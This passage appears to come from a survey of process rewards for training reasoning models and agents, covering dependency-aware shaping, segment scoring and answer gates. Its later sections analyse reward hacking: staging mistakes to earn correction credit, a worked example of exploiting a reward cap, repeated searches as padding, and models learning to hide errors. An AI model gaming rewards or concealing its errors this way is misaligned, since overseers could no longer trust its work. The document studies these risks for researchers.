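*Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) treats branches that never rejoin the path to the answer as ineffective, and one of its rewards favours reasoning with fewer isolated branches. That reward discourages the model from exploring paths that might fail. If unused branches earn nothing, as in the outcome credit above, a failed exploration only uses up tokens.

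*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. A shopping agent has to find a lotion of a certain size, scent and price. If it selects body wash by mistake, the size and scent it has already confirmed lose part of their credit because they depend on the product type, but the price keeps full credit. If the agent then selects lotion again, the size and scent regain the credit they lost. A confirmed requirement that lies d arrows after the nearest uncorrected error has weight e^(−λd). Each step's reward is the change in the average weighted progress.

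λ sets how much credit is taken away from work that rests on an uncorrected error. On household tasks in a simulated home, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded 90.2% of the time with no discount (λ = 0), 94.3% with λ = 0.5 and 84.2% when such work lost all its credit. Each setting had only one training run, and results vary between runs, but removing all credit did clearly worse than a mild discount.

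The structure mattered even more. When Chen and colleagues replaced the shopping requirements with a single chronological chain, so that an error affected everything after it, success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. A reward that counted only the steps before the first error helped on the household tasks, whose goals are chains, but hurt on shopping and web search.

### Splitting the chain into segments

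A simpler design would take the minimum step reward within each segment of a solution and then combine these minimums according to each segment's role. In the runners solution, the minimum is 0.95 for the set-up, 0.05 for the mistake and 0.95 for the repair. If we drop the mistake because the repair supersedes it, the product of the other two minimums is 0.90. This exact combination appears to be untested.

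Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, do something close to it with multiplication. A language model divides a computer-use session into groups of actions that serve the same subgoal, then scores each action within its group and each group's contribution to the task. An action's reward is

(action score) × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score).

A well-executed action with a score of 0.8 receives 0.8 in a group that fully advances the task and 0.08 in a useless one. The method judged 81.2% of a set of human-labelled actions correctly. Accuracy fell to 75.4% when the whole session was treated as one group, and to 76.3% when the group scores were removed.

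In reinforcement learning, it reached 34.5% success on three desktop applications, compared with 30.4% for outcome rewards alone. That 4.1-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated tests of the same trained agent, which was over 5 points.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) divides reasoning by correctness. When a solution reaches the right answer, a language model finds the step where the model being trained noticed an error, traces the error back to its cause, and judges the steps in between. Consecutive right steps are merged into one "thought", as are consecutive wrong ones. Each right thought earns +r and each wrong one −r, where r grows with how often the model being trained solves the problem. On hard problems r is small, so the model can use trial and error with little penalty.

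The runners solution gets +r, −r and +r, so its total is r. A solution with no mistakes counts as a single thought and also gets r. Writing more good steps in a row adds nothing, so a model can't raise its reward with this kind of padding, as it can under an ordinary sum.

He et al. treat wrong answers separately, because the corrections in them can't be trusted, and penalise only the thoughts that reappear in the final write-up. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.67 points on AIME 2024, or two problems out of 30.

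### Process rewards behind an answer check

Checking the final answer partly solves the problem without a graph or segments. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that added separate rewards for good behaviour to the reward for a right answer. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The paper's solution gives the behaviour rewards only when the answer is right.

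*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a softer gate,

g = η + (1 − η)Y,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With η = 0.2, a wrong answer keeps a fifth of its process credit. The paper chooses the other weights so that a properly formatted right answer always earns more than a wrong one. That puts the repaired runners solution above the unrepaired one, whichever rule combines the step scores.

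Among solutions with right answers, the rule for combining step rewards still determines how one with a corrected error scores against one with no errors. Taking the minimum would favour the error-free solution, which seems reasonable because avoiding an error is better than making and correcting one. The minimum does harm when it also scores a corrected solution no higher than a failed one, and the gate prevents that.

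Gan, Zhou and colleagues use the opposite gate. Like *VeriGate*, they apply the PRM only when every sampled answer is wrong. Modelling repair improved their results even though no solution in such a group has recovered completely. A failed solution can repair one error and fail because of another, so the PRM may still need to detect the repair.

### Can staged mistakes pay?

If corrections earn reward, a model might learn to make mistakes on purpose and then fix them. No published experiment seems to test this directly, but the formulas show that it could happen only if correcting a mistake adds more reward than making it takes away.

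Under the last-score rule, a model gains nothing by making a mistake on purpose and correcting it later, and it risks leaving the mistake uncorrected. In He and colleagues' method, the three thoughts together earn no more reward than one error-free thought. In Chen and colleagues' work, the undiscounted rewards telescope, so an agent that breaks a requirement and then restores it ends with the same total as before the break.

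That guarantee depends on leaving the rewards unchanged. Most of the runs by Chen and colleagues cap each step's reward at 0.3 in either direction, which they say can break the guarantee. One of their examples has four confirmed requirements, where the first two lead to the third and the third leads to the fourth. With λ = 1, breaking the first lowers progress from 1 to 0.376, but the cap reduces the penalty from 0.624 to 0.3. If the agent then removes the error in one step, progress rises to 0.75 and it earns the capped reward of 0.3. Reconfirming the requirement in the next step returns progress to 1 and earns 0.25, so the agent ends with a net reward of 0.25 and the same progress it started with.

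Agents showed no sign of learning this trick. In a comparison on the household tasks, the agent trained with these rewards picked up one wrong object, while an agent trained by a standard method picked up ten. Padding did occur on web search, where rewarding progress alone eventually led the agent to search repeatedly without answering.

Grading reflection for its own sake looks riskier. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) has a judge score reflections from 0 to 10. A reflection that calls a right step wrong, or a wrong step right, scores at most 2. One that finds and fixes a real error scores 6 to 8, and one that verifies the answer by a different method scores 9 or 10. The low scores deter false alarms, but a model could still earn a 6 to 8 by making an error on purpose and then correcting it.

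*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has a safeguard that would remove this incentive. A step earns reward only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above the highest level reached so far. If the value scores from the runners example stand in for this confidence, step 9 raises it from 0.4 to 0.97 but gets credit only for the 0.07 above the earlier high of 0.9. But correcting a genuine mistake also earns almost nothing, so the incentive to correct it has to come from the reward for the right answer.

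### Does punishing errors discourage doubt?

The opposite worry is that a model penalized for its errors will learn not to mention them. This risk depends largely on which steps are penalized. Under labels like those of Yang and colleagues, the step containing the error gets a low score and the correction gets a high one. If each label instead reflects whether everything so far is correct, the step where the model admits the error scores as badly as the error itself.

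A PRM that missed the error could make this worse. It would have scored steps 5 to 8 highly, and might not detect a problem until step 9, where the miscalculation is acknowledged. If its score then falls, the model being trained would have earned more reward by not mentioning the error. He et al. count reflective steps as correct so that training doesn't suppress self-correction, but their accuracy gains are for the whole method and don't show how much this choice contributes.

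The evidence that such suppression happens is indirect. Von Recum and colleagues' tests of confident rewrites suggest that it would be harmful for a model to stop expressing doubt. But when Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a model on the product, the rule that penalizes errors most heavily, it wrote phrases such as "let's check" more often, whether or not the phrases acknowledged real errors.

### Errors that can't be undone

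An agent can learn about its environment from an error. Qiu and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that asked for a column called "dataset" in a file that had none. The error message gave it a reason to look at the file's structure. Existing PRMs often scored such steps as fatal. Yet one of them approved a step in which the agent claimed to have drawn a risk zone on a map, although the zone wasn't visible in the saved image. This error was worse because no error message prompted the agent to correct it.

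Their own PRM gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct after feedback, and 0 for one that leads to a dead end. Compared with an otherwise similar PRM without the middle score, it slightly raised accuracy on data-analysis questions, from 38.0% to 39.8% for best-of-8 and from 39.8% to 40.9% for best-of-16. The agent gets the 0.5 for a correctable error even if it never corrects it.

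"Irrecoverable" here means a dead end in the analysis. Deleting the only copy of a file is a more permanent error, because no later step can restore the data, however well the agent explains what went wrong. Scoring the current state would still work if that state included the files as well as the argument, because the missing file would still count as a fault. A correctable error can also become permanent. The shopping agent can swap the body wash for lotion until it places the order, but not afterward.
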